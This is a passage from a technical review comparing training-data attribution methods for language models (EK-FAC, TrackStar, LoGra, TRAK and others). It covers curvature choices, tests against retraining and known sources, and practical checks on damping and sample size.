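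The weights affect the ranking most clearly when the gradients $\nabla u_i$ are linearly independent and there is no damping. Write the query gradient as $-\sum_i c_i\nabla u_i$ plus a part perpendicular to all of them. The score of example $i$ is then $n\,c_i(1-p_i)/w_i$. All three matrices give the same coefficient $c_i$, but they multiply it by different factors:

| Probability of the training label | Gauss-Newton, $1/p$ | Empirical Fisher, $1/(1-p)$ | TRAK, $1-p$ |
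|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

The Gauss-Newton matrix and TRAK both favour examples that the model fits badly, while the empirical Fisher favours those it fits well. The difference shrinks when many examples share each direction and their probabilities are similarly distributed across directions. The weights then average to about the same number in every direction, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order.

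### Tests against retraining

Li and colleagues provide the most informative comparison, because they vary both the method and the compression, which is the factor by which the projection shrinks each side of a layer's gradient. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 232,585 sequences from WikiText-103. They drew 100 random halves of the data, trained five models on each, and computed the linear datamodelling score (LDS) over 487 queries.

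| Method | Compression per side | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 8 | 0.058 |
| TrackStar | 8 | 0.262 |
| LoGra | 32 | 0.137 |
| LoGra | 16 | 0.214 |
| LoGra | 8 | 0.312 |
| LoRIF without low-rank storage | 4 | 0.388 |
| EK-FAC | none | 0.394 |

With the same compression, inverting the empirical Fisher raised the LDS from 0.058 to 0.312, so using the matrix was far better than using none, despite its theoretical faults. Compressing the gradients less then helped as much as a better matrix might have. At a compression factor of 4, an empirical Fisher that kept only its largest directions came within 0.006 of EK-FAC's score, well inside the uncertainty of about 0.012 on each score. This version needed 2,298 GiB to store its gradients, which is why LoRIF normally compresses them further.

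Retraining OLMo-3-7B would have taken too much compute, so Li and colleagues took one training step on each method's eight top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the query text rose. It rose 0.41% for gradient similarity and 0.55% for LoGra with the same projection. If the step is plain gradient descent, gradient similarity predicts its effect to first order, so the test should favour gradient similarity. LoGra's advantage is therefore encouraging, but the effect of a single step is weak evidence of what retraining would do.

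Quirke and colleagues compared EK-FAC and TrackStar on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, with 50 queries and 400 retrained models. They report an LDS of 0.257 ± 0.015 for EK-FAC and 0.184 ± 0.015 for TrackStar. They consider this result consistent with TrackStar's compression of each module's gradient to 1,024 numbers, whereas EK-FAC used full gradients. MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, reached 0.983, so noise in the retraining cannot explain the low scores of the other two methods. Both lose accuracy by working from the final model, and that loss is much larger than the difference between their scores.

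In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used leave-one-out retraining instead of random subsets. They continued pretraining three language models on 512 short sequences from WikiText-2 for only 16 optimiser steps. They then replayed the run 50 times, each time removing one sequence from its original batch, and measured the change in loss on 64 other sequences. The table gives the rank correlation between attribution scores and measured changes, averaged over those 64 sequences.

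| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, Bergson's version | 0.681 | 0.432 | did not fit in memory |
| EK-FAC, dattri-LLM's version | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |
| EK-FAC with projection | 0.699 | 0.420 | 0.303 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 |

On GPT-2 and Qwen, projection hardly affected EK-FAC, so it alone probably does not explain why TrackStar did worse there. On OLMo, projection lowered EK-FAC's correlation by 0.1, to below TrackStar's. Liu and colleagues used a single seed per model. They left gradient similarity out of this test, so the table does not show how much either matrix improved on using no matrix.

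### Tests against known sources

Another kind of test checks whether a method retrieves training text that contains the relevant fact or construction. Sindlinger and colleagues tested four grammatical phenomena, such as reflexive pronouns, and facts about the world. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences containing each property. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the one trained without those sentences got wrong, then searched up to about five million training sentences for influential ones.

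K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena, TrackStar did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was generally the weakest. The share of relevant sentences among the top ten ranged from a best of 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars" to 30% for reflexive pronouns. For facts, it was at most 35% for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. BM25, a standard keyword search, retrieved relevant sentences perfectly for reflexive pronouns.

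TrackStar's lead on facts may not come from the empirical Fisher. The fact queries follow fixed templates, such as "X was born in Y", and TrackStar's mixture reduces the weight of directions that the queries share. That would suppress the template, so more of the remaining signal would come from the names. The result also comes from one training seed and few facts, with 52 meeting the criterion for the first model and 261 for the second.

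Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so that the source of each answer was certain. One task taught new functions that always return the same value. They measured recall, the share of a fact's supporting documents that a method ranked at the top:

| Method | One document per fact | 50 documents per fact |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | about 0.9 | below 0.1 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 |
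| Other gradient methods, including LoGra and TrackStar | below 0.35 | below 0.35 |

Adding irrelevant documents worded like the queries drove TRAK's recall to nearly zero and also hurt EK-FAC. Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the training gradient. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $1-p$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. A token that the model has learned to predict confidently therefore contributes almost nothing, even if it states the fact in question. Removing this factor and averaging only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised recall by an average of 35 percentage points for TrackStar and 72 for gradient similarity across their tasks. When the average covered the top ten tokens, gradient similarity with both changes achieved nearly perfect recall on the function task without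 a curvature matrix.

The factor $1-p$ belongs in the influence formula because a document that the finished model has fully learned has little further effect on the model, even if the model learned the fact from that document. Retrieval tests measure the document's original contribution, so a method can score better on them by departing from the influence formula. The empirical Fisher favours well-fitted examples, which partly counteracts the factor $1-p$, so a good retrieval result would not show that it approximates curvature well.

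Yu and colleagues also removed the top-ranked documents from an existing fact-tracing dataset and retrained the model, averaging over eight seeds. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 30% with EK-FAC's ranking, 8% with TRAK's and 7% with gradient similarity's. After both changes, it fell by 46% with EK-FAC's ranking and 23% with gradient similarity's. The curvature correction therefore still helped on this dataset when the training gradients were better.

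### What changes along with the labels

EK-FAC and TrackStar differ in their labels, matrix approximation, projection and normalisation. Sindlinger and colleagues state that their K-FAC uses labels drawn from the model, unlike the 2018 version of EK-FAC. They also project and normalise the gradients for all three methods, which makes their comparison fairer than most. But TrackStar still mixes in query gradients, and it estimates its matrix after projection, whereas K-FAC estimates its factors before projection.

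In Li and colleagues' results, LoGra and TrackStar differed by 0.05 in LDS at a compression of 8, although both use training labels. TrackStar differs from LoGra in its mixing and normalisation, so these could produce much of a gap like the 0.07 one between EK-FAC and TrackStar in Quirke and colleagues' test, without any change of labels.

TrackStar normalises every transformed gradient to length 1, which suits retrieval better than predicting the effects of retraining. Even in retrieval, normalisation can bias results towards very short texts. Sindlinger and colleagues found that, for facts, 22% of the top sentences in their Wikipedia experiment were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

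A common rule, used by both LoGra and EK-FAC, sets the damping to a tenth of the matrix's average eigenvalue. This does not make the two matrices equivalent. In the earlier linear model with two examples, whose scores should be 0.2 and 2, the rule adds damping of about 0.025. This changes the empirical Fisher's scores from 20 and 2 to 3.3 and 1.9, so the distortion is much smaller but the order is still wrong.

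Isolating the effect of the labels would require fitting the same Kronecker approximation twice on the same model, once with training labels and once with labels drawn from the model's predictions, while keeping the layers, projection and normalisation fixed. The comparison would also have to cover a range of damping values for each version, since the two matrices have different scales. The closest existing comparison is Mlodozeniec and colleagues' test on diffusion models, in which the Gauss-Newton matrix had only a small advantage. For language models, the near tie between EK-FAC and the lightly compressed empirical Fisher also suggests a small effect. But the two methods approximate their matrices differently, so errors from EK-FAC's Kronecker form could be offsetting an advantage of the true Fisher.

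### Checking a score before using it

The linear system can be solved accurately even when the curvature matrix has little effect on the result. When Yao and colleagues used an empirical Fisher from 32 examples, multiplying the query gradient by the inverse barely changed its direction (the cosine between the gradient before and after was 0.987). The solver's relative error was only about one in a million, and the small matrix it inverted was numerically easy to invert, with a condition number of 2.55.

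The most direct check is therefore to compute that cosine and the rank correlation between the final scores and plain gradient similarity. If both are close to 1, the matrix has almost no effect on the scores, whether because the damping is too heavy, the sample is too small or the curvature is similar in all the directions that matter. For a method that scales gradients to length 1, the right baseline is the cosine between the raw gradients, because normalisation alone could make the scores differ from plain gradient similarity.

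Varying the damping by a factor of 10 in each direction shows whether the ranking depends on this arbitrary setting. It is better to compare the rankings themselves than a summary such as retrieval precision, which can stay almost constant while the scores change substantially. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, a tenfold change in damping moved average precision by at most 1.4 percentage points. But in a smaller check, different ways of applying K-FAC gave scores with rank correlations as low as 0.20, although precision differed by at most 6 points.

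A ranking can also be stable as the damping changes because the matrix covers too few directions. If only 3% of the query gradient's squared length lies in the span of the sampled gradients, the inverse divides the component holding the other 97% by the damping, which doesn't change that component's direction. The cosine between the preconditioned gradient and the original therefore can't fall below $\sqrt{0.97} \approx 0.985$ at any damping. Reducing the damping would not add curvature in the directions the sampled gradients miss.

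Varying both the sample and its size tests this more directly. Yao and colleagues found that separate samples of 32 examples gave similar results even though each captured little of the gradient. Doubling the sample size increased the captured share by a factor of only about 1.3. If that rate continued, capturing ten times as much would require nearly nine doublings, or about 14,000 examples. Yao and colleagues chose EK-FAC instead, because it estimates curvature from each layer's inputs and output gradients and is not confined to the span of a few whole-model gradients.

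If a method can fit its matrix with either the training labels or labels sampled from the model, a practitioner can fit it both ways and compare the rankings of training examples. If the rankings agree over a reasonable range of damping, and both differ clearly from the ranking by gradient similarity, the choice of Fisher matters little for that model and query. If they disagree, the practitioner can compare the predicted probabilities of the examples whose ranks changed to see whether the empirical Fisher ranks examples higher when the model already fits them well.
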